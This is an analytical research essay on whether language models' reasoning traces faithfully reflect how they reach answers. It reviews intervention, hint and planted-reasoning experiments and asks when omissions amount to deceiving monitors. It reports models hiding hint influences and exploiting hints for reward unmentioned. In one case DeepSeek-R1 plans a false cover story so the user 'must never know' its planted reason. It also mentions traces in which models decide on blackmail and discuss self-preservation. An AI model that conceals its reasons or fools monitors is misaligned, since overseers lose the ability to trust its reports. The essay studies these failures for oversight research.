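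Højmark and colleagues' results give some reason to measure the two texts separately. In their targeted tests, two checkpoints from the o3 training run reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any mention of the grader in the trace. This does not show there were two agents, since a single agent can also leave its reasons unstated.

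## Arithmetic answers that do not depend on the working shown

Finding out whether a model's reasoning and its final answer come from one decision-maker or two takes experiments on incentives. Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning trace is easier. Researchers can keep the prompt the same, replace the trace, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the trace contains, the trace did not produce it, even if the reasoning looks convincing.

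Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. All four are now old, and none had hidden reasoning, so the user saw both the working and the answer that followed it.

### Changing the instruction or the working

Bao and colleagues divide each exchange into three variables: the instruction (Z), the working (X) and the answer (Y). The instruction includes the task description and any remarks around the question, but the question itself stays fixed.

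One experiment keeps the instruction fixed and replaces the working with either a correct solution or a corrupted copy of the model's own, to test whether the working affects the answer. The corrupted copy has random numbers put in for mathematics problems, and the last third of its statements negated for logic problems. A second experiment keeps the working fixed and changes the instruction, to test whether the instruction directly affects the answer. Either GPT-4 rewords the instruction, for example as a request to a chef or a detective, or a remark is added that suggests a wrong answer.

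The average treatment effect of replacing the working is

ATE = E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z),

where do(X) means that the experimenter has set X, and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect is therefore just the change in accuracy.

McNemar's test then shows whether the change in accuracy is larger than chance would explain. It uses only the questions whose answers went from right to wrong (b of them) or from wrong to right (c of them), and its statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). If 60 answers change in these ways, a split of 45 to 15 gives 15, well above the cut-off of about 6.6 for the 1% significance level that Bao and colleagues use. A split of 30 to 30 gives 0, so they would find no effect even though the new working had changed 60 answers. They would also miss any wrong answer that changed to a different wrong answer.

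The two tests together give four possible causal structures:

| Structure | Working affects answer | Instruction affects answer directly | Suggested reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The working explains an answer that the model reached some other way |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
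| Isolation | No | No | The answer comes straight from the question, or from chance |

Across 24 combinations of model and task, Bao and colleagues found four causal chains, five common causes, ten full connections and five cases of isolation. Only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 showed a causal chain.

### Addition, multiplication and word problems

GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy varied as follows:

| Condition | Addition | Multiplication | School word problems | Logic (ProofWriter) |
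|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own working | 0.782 | 0.454 | 0.742 | 0.520 |
| Correct working | 0.768 | 0.638 | 1.000 | 0.777 |
| Corrupted working | 0.764 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.427 |
| Own working, reworded instruction | 0.532 | 0.488 | 0.742 | 0.517 |
| Own working, wrong answer suggested | 0.228 | 0.412 | 0.746 | 0.503 |
| Structure | Common cause | Full connection | Causal chain | Full connection |

Accuracy was almost the same whether the working was right, wrong or the model's own. Suggesting a wrong answer cut accuracy from 0.782 to 0.228, and the model scored only 0.198 after such a suggestion even when it was given correct working. On word problems, by contrast, corrupted working made nearly every answer wrong, and suggestions had no effect.

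In tests by Bao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo got 96.2% of six-digit additions right when asked for the sum alone, but 67.4% when it wrote out the working first. The prompt for the working told it to fill in a template digit by digit, which it did poorly. When adding 625,126 and 542,611, for example, it handled the ones and tens correctly but then took the wrong digit for the hundreds column.

In 64.8% of the additions, the working was wrong but the sum was right. Both were right in only 2.6%. GPT-4 gave the right sum almost every time, but its working was wrong in 74.6% of cases. A reader who checked the columns would notice these inconsistencies, but would have no such clue in the 25.4% of cases where GPT-4 got both right. The intervention tests suggest that its sums did not depend on the working in those cases either.

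The opposite happened in multiplication, where GPT-3.5-turbo followed correct working with a wrong answer 44% of the time, usually because it failed to collect or add up the partial products. GPT-4 made a similar mistake, adding 3,432, 17,160 and 514,800 to get 533,392 instead of 535,392. These answers are also inconsistent with the working, yet they depend heavily on it, as the fall to zero with corrupted working shows. An inconsistent answer therefore does not by itself show that the model ignored its working.

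The result for word problems may look stronger than it is. A worked solution normally ends with the answer, so a model that copied the last number would score perfectly with correct working and close to zero with corrupted working. The result also depends on how the working is corrupted. Bao and colleagues report that negating the beginning or middle of a logic trace had little effect, which is why they negated the end. When they shuffled the steps, the models usually ignored the shuffled text and started again.

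### Hidden thinking and visible steps

Some of the same researchers later extended the method to reasoning models. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) add a fourth variable, T, for the reasoning trace that comes before the visible response. X now stands for the steps the model shows the user in that response.

DeepSeek-R1 normally got 99.6% of additions right. It got 99.4% right with randomised thinking, but only 27.8% with randomised visible steps. For multiplication, its accuracy was 99.0% normally, 98.8% with randomised thinking and 65.2% with randomised visible steps.

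It would be easy to conclude that the thinking does nothing, but the test cannot establish this. When Fu and colleagues randomise the thinking, they keep the instruction and the visible steps as they were:

ATE = E(Y | Z, X, do(T)) − E(Y | Z, X).

This measures only the direct effect of the thinking (T) on the answer (Y). Suppose the model works out a sum in its thinking, copies the columns into its visible steps (X) and reads the answer off them. The thinking then determines the answer, but it does so through the visible steps, which the experimenter has held fixed. Replacing the thinking with nonsense doesn't change the answer, because the model can still read it off the correct steps.

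To capture the whole effect, an experimenter has to change the thinking and let the model regenerate everything after it, as in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026). *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) separates the two stages differently, by testing whether the model keeps reasoning after its thinking has ended.

The same limitation applies to the instruction. A test with fixed working cannot detect the effect of a suggested wrong answer that changes the working and, through it, the final answer, so a model with a perfect causal chain could still be very suggestible.

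### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Fu and colleagues found a causal chain in 30% of cases for ordinary language models and 63% for reasoning models. The training method seemed to matter more than the presence of hidden thinking. QwQ-32B, trained mainly through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, showed a causal chain on five of six tasks. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained by distillation to imitate the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did so on three, no more than an ordinary instruction-following model built from the same base.

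Fu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The number of tasks with a causal chain rose from one to four out of six. That count overstates the change, because on average the answers depended slightly less on the working after training. Corrupting the steps caused 61.2% of the largest possible loss of accuracy before training and 58.7% after it. The improvement came from a drop in the effect of suggesting a wrong answer, from 7.5% to 5.5%.

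Some of the reclassified tasks had been close to the threshold. On the logic benchmark LogiQA, the effect of a suggestion fell from 3.1% to 1.9%, which was enough to change the classification from full connection to causal chain. On FOLIO, another logic benchmark, an effect of 3.8% had counted as no effect even before training, probably because the test used only 204 FOLIO questions, compared with 600 from LogiQA. On addition problems, the model became more suggestible, with the effect rising from 7.2% to 20.4%.

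The choice of interventions can change the classification too. The 2024 paper classified GPT-4's reasoning on school word problems as a causal chain because correct working raised its accuracy significantly. The extension counts only harmful interventions, and it classified the same model on the same task as isolation because corrupted working barely lowered its accuracy, from 0.948 to 0.932.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, dispute the benefit of reinforcement learning more directly. They cut off the reasoning trace after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full trace. If the answer was just as likely from the start, the trace scores near zero. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, the score fell on 19 of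 them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly gave similar accuracy.

These results can be reconciled with those of Fu and colleagues. Cutting off a trace tests only how much the answer depends on the working, and reinforcement learning had not increased that dependence on average in the earlier experiment either. Both studies are consistent with training that makes answers more accurate, and sometimes less suggestible, without making them depend more on the reasoning.

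Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues took eight tasks on which a model scored near zero and trained it to imitate 64 reasoning traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before applying reinforcement learning. The final score was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the traces. Distillation may have little effect on its own but give a model a way of working that reinforcement learning can then reward.

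Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object to the measurement itself. Cutting off a trace or inserting errors changes the information in it, so the answer may change simply because a useful sentence has gone. They shuffle the lines instead and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes:

F = ℓ(original trace) − average ℓ(shuffled traces),

where ℓ is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. To compare the methods, they inserted a sentence that gave away the answer at different places in a trace. A score based on cutting the trace off varied from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the place, while the shuffling score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12. When they rewarded models for high scores on the cutting test, average traces shrank to 350 tokens, against 1,890 under ordinary training, and contained less useful information.

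This is a good reason to distrust high scores on the older tests. But shuffling can also mislead, because the column sums in an addition mean much the same in any order, so a model could rely on them completely and still get a low score.

### Difficulty and position

Difficulty helps explain the addition result. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, change one step of a trace that had led to a correct answer, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. When the change altered numbers, Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school word problems but in 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. GPT-3.5-turbo could add without its working, so its answers were less likely to depend on it.

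Differences in procedure help explain why the 3.9% is so far from GPT-3.5-turbo's collapse on word problems. Bao and colleagues replaced numbers throughout the working and then asked for an answer, while Jia and Mu altered a single step and gave the model room to recover. Jia and Mu classify 94.5% of the continuations on word problems as silently ignoring the error. That figure is less reliable than the rate at which errors reached the answer, because the line between ignoring an error and openly correcting it shifts a great deal with the wording of the judge's prompt.

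Jia and Mu also tested a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which followed errors less often than Gemma on everything except the word problems. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the model was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so the result is only weak evidence of how reinforcement learning directly affects a model.

Some parts of a trace affect the answer much more than others. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made reasoning models answer after each sentence and looked for the sentence that raised their confidence the most. On average, that sentence came 43–68% of the way through the trace in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, and 13–23% of the way through in a Gemma 4 model. The later text often included rechecking and expressions of doubt but hardly changed the answer.

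They then altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when the altered numbers came after that sentence, and 61% of the time when they came before it. The setup somewhat favours the higher figure, because the model could still read the intact earlier text when the later numbers were altered, but the researchers had removed everything that followed when they altered the earlier ones.

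Treating the whole trace as a single variable hides such differences. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) instead build a causal model with a variable for each unit of one trace. As with the actor and critic, our findings depend partly on which variables we include.

### Misleading working without an intention to mislead

A model may show column addition above a correct total without having used it to get that total, though readers will naturally assume that it did. This mistake matters to a pupil who is learning the method, or to a monitor that relies on the working to judge how the model reached its answer. A user who only wants the total is not misled about it.

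Under the one-agent model, the working is deceptive only if the agent wrote it to affect what the reader does. None of these experiments varied what a reader would do, and the diagrams include no readers or utilities. A simpler explanation for the working in the addition case is that the model was prompted to show it. If training rewarded only correct answers and the answer did not depend on the trace, changing the trace could not change the reward. The trace would then fail the second check for a terminal arrow, and we would have no grounds for calling it a decision.

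One agent can produce two unrelated texts, so the common-cause structure, in which the instruction affects the working and the answer separately, does not show that there are two agents. If we assume a separate trace-writer, we still need to give it a utility that depends on what readers believe. Preference ratings could supply one, since raters, whether people or other models, may prefer answers with tidy working.

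Bao and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B offer weak evidence that training on preferences between responses makes answers depend less on the working. The average effect of the working on accuracy fell from 0.179 to 0.138 after this training. However, the model's overall accuracy also fell, which left less accuracy for corrupted working to reduce.

The evidence therefore best supports calling this inconsistency, whether we treat the system as one decision-maker or two. To make a case for deception, an experimenter could train one copy of a model with raters who see the working and another with raters who see only the answer. If only the first copy learned to write plausible working that its answers did not depend on, we would have some reason to think that the working was there to impress the raters.

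## A hint that changes the answer and is missing from the reasoning

Suggesting a wrong answer made GPT-3.5-turbo much worse at addition. Such suggestions are also a convenient way to test whether a trace is faithful, because the experimenter has added one known influence on the answer and only has to check whether the trace mentions it.

### The standard experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the usual version of this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

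1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the second trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 30 of 100 answers and 12 of those 30 traces acknowledge it, the rate is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count because the traces had no influence to report.

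The third step can include cases where the hint made no difference, because a model that picks its words at random may change its answer anyway. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B hints towards the right answer on problems it had just got wrong. When they asked again without a hint, the model solved 59% of the problems on which the hint had seemed to work. This is less of a worry in Young's experiment, which used hints towards a specific wrong option and turned off random sampling.

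### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right option was always in the same position. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The traces contained arguments for the wrong answers but didn't mention the pattern.

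Those models had not been trained to reason at length. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young adds that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

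Young's own rates are higher, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depend heavily on the type of hint:

| Hint | What the model reads | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question list this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
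| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the two studies used different criteria for an acknowledgement. Different criteria can change the score greatly. The table uses the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models. For the professor hint, it counted 97.3% of the same traces as faithful, compared with Sonnet's 53.9%. Many traces apparently mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

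Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, use a stricter criterion, which requires the trace to state the decision to tailor the answer to the user. Their hints reveal what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model learns the user's politics from a short profile or has to infer them from material such as emails. A trace that mentions those politics and then argues in line with them, without stating the decision to tailor the answer, doesn't meet the criterion.

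All 15 models stated this decision less often when they had to infer the preference. They also stated it less often when the information came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when the same words were in the user's message. This matters because models working as agents get much of their information from tools. Misreading probably doesn't explain the omissions, since each of the 11 models tested on this point identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time.

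### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace is a short summary of a large computation and has to leave things out. A trace that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

To test this, they sampled many traces for each question and measured how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. With a professor's suggestion, the rate for gemma-3-4b rose to nearly 90% at 16 samples. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but it would happen even if each trace mentioned the hint purely by chance. If every trace had an independent 13% chance of doing so, the probability of at least one mention in 16 would be

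1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A monitor normally reads only one trace, and in this example that trace would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Their other argument, which is stronger, separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer given a prompt and a trace. The two effects, averaged over questions, are

- direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)
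- indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added to the prompt but the trace is still the one the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt has no hint but the trace is the one the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the probability starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.5 when only the hint is added and to 0.6 when only the trace is replaced. The direct effect is then 0.3 and the indirect effect is 0.4.

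With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models in the main experiment, on all three sets of questions, so the hint still influenced answers through traces that did not mention the professor. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, most of the effect was usually direct. However, the judge that looked for mentions found only 31% of those the researchers found by hand, so some traces classed as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

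### Faithfulness metrics that point the wrong way

Zaman and Srivastava also report that other metrics rate many of these traces as faithful, more than half in some models. One of these metrics counts a trace as faithful if replacing all of it with an ellipsis changes the answer. Like the interventions on arithmetic working, it measures whether the answer depends on the trace, not whether the trace gives the real reasons for the answer.

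*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares such metrics with human judgments of individual traces. On logic questions, the metric based on removing steps from the trace did worse than chance at matching the human labels for three of four models. The metric based on inserting mistakes did better, but its agreement with the labels was at most 29.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Angdembay and colleagues analysed a later release of the same data. Their main example is a metric that removes one step at a time and averages the change in the probability of the answer a:

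score = (1/T) · Σᵢ |P(a | full trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|,

where T is the number of steps. A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful trace. But given one faithful and one unfaithful trace, the metric ranked them correctly only 35% of the time, so it would have done better upside down.

They suggest that a model that has solved a problem itself can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its trace gets a low score. A model that has built an argument around a given answer may be unable to recover that answer without the argument, so its trace gets a high score. This fits the finding that, on easy problems, models often ignore errors in their working.

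Human labels are not ground truth, since annotators cannot see what happened inside the model and may be influenced by whether the answer is right. In this release, 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers, compared with about 52% in the version described in the benchmark's paper. Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the test on traces with hints, where the label comes from the change in the answer. The metric again scored faithful traces lower than unfaithful ones. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the faithful traces all came from problems that the model could solve unaided, and the researchers' explanation predicts low scores for those traces.

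Angdembay and colleagues also cite *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), which tested related metrics on cases built to have known labels and found that some did worse than chance. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar reversal for one of its own metrics, which measures whether the trace is necessary for the answer. The metric ranked two models in the opposite order to what would be expected given how often their traces acknowledged hints.

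A language model prompted to judge the traces did better, ranking 78% of pairs correctly, but its accuracy was only 68% on wrong answers, compared with 83% on right ones. When the hint is known, checking whether the trace acknowledges it still seems the most direct test, although it tests only for the influence the experimenter chose.

### Faithful traces and successful monitors

Developers often care more about whether a monitor can catch bad behaviour than about how a trace relates to the computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a chain from the model's internal computation to its trace, its answer and then the monitor's verdict. Faithfulness concerns the link from computation to trace. A behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor can detect it better than a simple baseline. They argue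 that evidence for one link does not establish another. They also treat as separate questions whether anyone can see the trace and whether researchers can locate a compact mechanism for the behaviour inside the model.

In one of their studies, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 398 questions with and without a hint in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. It chose the endorsed option 112 times, including on 48 questions that it had answered correctly without the hint. The monitor, GPT-5.4, received the question, the reasoning trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. It correctly classified all 22 answers in the test, 11 that the hint had changed and 11 that it had not.

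This perfect score is no evidence that the trace was faithful or even useful. All the changed answers were wrong and all the others were right, so a rule that ignored the trace would also have scored 22 out of 22. About 73% of the traces in the selected set mentioned the expert, but a trace can mention the expert without correctly describing the expert's influence.

Li and colleagues looked for that influence inside the model by copying activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. They measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer:

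R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted),

where m is the correct answer's lead over the hinted one. An R of 1 would mean full restoration. They hoped to find a place in the model where copying helped more when the hint had changed the answer than when it had not. One of their seven tests seemed to find one, but the result did not hold up in stricter tests. They could therefore detect the hint's effect without being able to check the trace's account of it.

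Their other study, on security flaws in computer code, had the opposite result. Suppressing an internal signal linked to one of the model's stated reasoning steps changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step had some effect on the answer. A jury of three models was then given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its grades were right 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. The jury accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow, although the functions all stop at the first null character.

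Gema and colleagues measured how much a trace helps a monitor detect tailored answers. Without the trace, their monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one a little over 70% of the time. Adding the trace raised this by only one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when the preference came from a tool.

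Deception requires a false belief in the reader. If a monitor can tell from the answer alone that the hint influenced it, a trace that omits the hint does not deceive the monitor. A monitor can also form a false belief by misjudging an honest trace, but in that case nobody has deceived it.

### Applying the definition of deception

Suppose a monitor sends an answer for review if it depended on a hint and approves it otherwise. The monitor reads a trace that does not mention the hint and approves an answer that the hint changed. It then believes that the hint did not decide the answer, because it would have sent the answer for review had it known that the hint did. Under the definition Sahbane and colleagues use, this is deception only if the sender does not share this belief and intended to cause the approval.

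In the one-agent model, the same agent writes the trace and chooses the answer. It chose the answer because of the hint, contrary to φ, so it is unlikely to sincerely believe φ. An agent with no belief either way would also meet the condition of not believing φ. Whether the omission is deceptive therefore depends on why the agent left out the hint.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if the monitor approves the answer and 0 if not, and the monitor rejects any answer whose trace credits the hint. Omitting the hint earns 1 and crediting it earns 0. If approval were guaranteed, crediting the hint would also earn 1, so omitting it would have no advantage. By Ward and colleagues' test, the agent omitted the hint to get approval and deceived the monitor. If the agent gained nothing from approval, the omission would not be deception under this test.

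The experiments offer little sign of such a motive. Gema and colleagues told models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning. They measured how often models followed a preference without saying so, and compared preferences from a tool with preferences from the user. The warning changed the gap between the two rates by at most seven percentage points in any model, and not in a consistent direction. This is only indirect evidence about motive, because the warning attached no penalty to disclosure.

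Concealment also doesn't easily explain which hints models disclose. A writer who wanted to avoid trouble would hide the stolen answer key first, yet Young's models acknowledged it more often than any other hint. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a stolen answer key seems more worth mentioning than a reminder of an earlier answer.

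Users normally see only the answer, not the reasoning. In a rough keyword search, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell users. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are often brief and leave out most of the reasoning. The omission can still mislead. Someone who mentions a professor's view and sees the model agree may think that two sources support it when there is only one. To show that the model deceived this person, we would need evidence that it left out the hint to create that impression.

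### Can dividing the system remove the deception?

In the two-agent model, one agent writes the trace and another chooses the answer. The trace-writer sees the hint in the prompt but may not know that the answerer will follow it. If it would have said so had it known, then by the behavioural test it believes φ, and its false account is a sincere mistake. The answerer knows what it is acting on, but it chooses after the trace is finished and has said nothing about its reasons. In this case, the monitor ends up with a false belief although neither agent deceived it.

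Zaman and Srivastava's results suggest where this account is most plausible. A direct effect bypasses the trace, so the trace-writer could easily be unaware of it. In Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the answer key in the metadata was negative, so the trace by itself made the hinted answer less likely. That looks rather like two decision-makers favouring different answers, although a single network with competing influences could behave the same way. An indirect effect is harder to reconcile with an unaware trace-writer, because the hint changed what it wrote. Still, the hint might have swayed the trace-writer without its being able to tell, and a hint in the prompt gives less evidence on this point than a thought planted in the trace.

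One objection is that this clears the system of deception too easily, since almost any deceiver could be divided into a part that speaks and a part that knows better. In the earlier example of the shop assistant, we could say that the trace-writer sincerely compared battery life and weight while the answerer chose based on the commission. The customer would still get the same recommendation and the monitor would still read the same misleading trace, so it seems wrong that merely describing the system as two parts could remove the deception.

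The causal test for counting agents partly resolves this objection, because under that test the trace and the answer can count as the work of separate agents only if they respond to different incentives. Even if a shared reward is only weak evidence of a single agent, it is no reason to assume there are two.

Even if the division is justified, the same weights, shaped by the same training, produce both the reasoning and the answer. So we can ask whether the whole system, including its training, keeps the trace-writer uninformed because that makes readers more likely to accept the answers. Similarly, a company that never tells its press officer about a product's faults can deceive its customers through statements the press officer sincerely believes.

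To test a model for this, developers could train one copy with a monitor whose approval affects the reward and another whose answers always get approval. If only the second learned to report the hints that moved its answers, the first copy's silence would have served to win approval. The system as a whole would then meet the condition of intention even if its trace-writer did not, and it could do so without knowing that φ was false. Training that responds to approval but not to the truth of the trace resembles the sender in the war game who always defends, whether strong or weak.

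If both copies left out the hint equally often, the omission would not depend on approval. In that case, neither the trace-writer nor the whole system would have deceived the monitor. The developers would still be responsible for a trace that misleads its readers, and they could correct it by changing the training.

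## Planted reasoning that the model uses and then does not disclose

In the hint experiments, the hint that influenced the answer was in the prompt, and the trace could omit it. An experimenter can also write the influence into the trace itself, where the model will almost certainly read it, and then ask the model to explain its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* reports such an experiment on three open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

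### Einstein left off the list

The researchers wrote 50 requests for five-item lists, each with one item that the models almost always include, such as Einstein in a list of the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They planted a passage in the trace with an instruction to leave this item out and a reason for doing so, then let the model continue reasoning and answer. The reason was either extreme (Einstein was human, and the writer hated humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name).

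The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. Another model, gpt-oss-20B, judged whether the reply disclosed the planted reason. A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave that reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of 500 sampled replies.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
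|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the usual item, nothing planted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the usual item, extreme reason planted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the usual item, plausible reason planted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies that disclose the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies that disclose the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Replies that disclose an obviously correct reason | 97.3% | 98.7% | 95.2% |

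The planted text clearly changed the answers, but the models' replies rarely mentioned the extreme reason. Most of those that left it out gave an unrelated explanation, such as a wish to cover a range of fields.

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates are uncertain because the paper says in one place that the follow-up question came only after changed answers, and in another that it came after all 30,000 answers. If it came after all of them, DeepSeek-R1 was often asked why it had left out an item that was on its list. Its disclosure rate among changed answers could then be as high as 63% (35.3/56.4) when the planted reasons were plausible. When they were extreme, it could be at most 7% (5.1/73.6), so the main result would still hold.

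The shouting and hatred in the planted reasoning do not seem to explain the low disclosure rates. The models disclosed the reason 3.1–19.2% of the time when the researchers toned down the wording, and 2.8–19.6% of the time when the researchers replaced the hatred with a wish to deceive humans.

The last row of the table is a check on the judge. Here the planted text gave a good reason for leaving out an item that didn't belong, such as Newton, who lived long before the 20th century. The high rates show that the judge can recognise a disclosed reason, but not that the models consulted their traces, because anyone asked about Newton would give the same reason. A more telling comparison would be to delete the earlier trace before asking the question and count how often the explanation still matched the planted reason.

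It is also unclear whether the planted reason caused the omission. The Qwen models left the item out about as often when the reason was plausible as when it was extreme, so the instruction to leave it out may have been the main cause. If so, "my reasoning told me to leave him out" would be a more accurate explanation than "I hate humans", but it might not count as disclosure.

The researchers also measured a pattern of activations associated with sycophancy in Qwen3-8B. Just before the model began its reply, the average reading was +0.25 for replies that failed to disclose the extreme reason, −0.29 for those that disclosed it and −0.26 when nothing had been planted. The model therefore seems to have been in a different state before it began writing explanations that left the reason out. But it disclosed the extreme reason in only 1% of replies, so the −0.29 average rests on few cases. The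 pattern associated with dishonesty was less strongly linked to the false explanations than the sycophancy pattern was.

### Three texts and their readers

The later explanation adds a third text to the causal diagram:

| Text | Arrows in from | Arrows out to |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Prompt | Answer, explanation, monitor's decision |
| Answer | Prompt, trace | Explanation, user's decision |
| Explanation | Prompt, trace, answer, user's question | User's decision |

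The link from the trace to the explanation matters most. A model can report its earlier reasoning only if that text is still in its context when the user asks. The explanation comes after the answer and can't affect it, so any purpose it serves must involve what the user thinks or does next.

Developers can reward this third text separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to admit to undesirable behaviour in an output separate from its main answer. OpenAI says it rewards this output solely for honesty. Under the causal test for counting agents, an explanation with a separate reward could be the work of a separate agent.

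### A cover story planned in the trace

Two case studies with DeepSeek-R1 show what the model wrote between the question and the explanation. In both, the system prompt described the thinking as private and visible to the user only with the model's permission. The planted passage was a profane version of the extreme reason. It described the omission as "my own decision" and included a request for a final list without Einstein, but no instruction to hide the reason.

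In the first case study, the model continued from the planted passage, chose Curie, Bohr, Fermi, Feynman and Turing, and expressed satisfaction with its "rebellion". When the user asked about Einstein, the model referred back to a resentment of humanity in its new trace, wrote that it could not reveal this, and planned an explanation based on dates. It ended the trace by resolving that the user must never know.

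The reply said the list favoured scientists whose defining work had its main effects later in the century. That claim doesn't fit the list, which begins with Marie Curie and cites her Nobel Prizes of 1903 and 1911.

Anyone who believes the reply has a false belief about why Einstein is missing, and the trace is good evidence that the model doesn't hold that belief. To test whether the model intended this, we could guarantee that the user will be satisfied with any explanation and see whether the model discloses the planted reason. The researchers didn't run this test, so the evidence that it did is the plan.

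A model's stated plans seem to be better evidence of what drives its behaviour than its stated motives. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied traces in which models decided to blackmail someone. They regenerated the reasoning until a given idea no longer appeared and measured how much the decision changed. Removing statements about self-preservation made almost no difference, while removing plans had a larger effect. The resentment in DeepSeek-R1's trace may likewise have had little influence on its reply, but the reply followed the plan closely, from the argument about dates to the remark that Einstein was among the honourable mentions.

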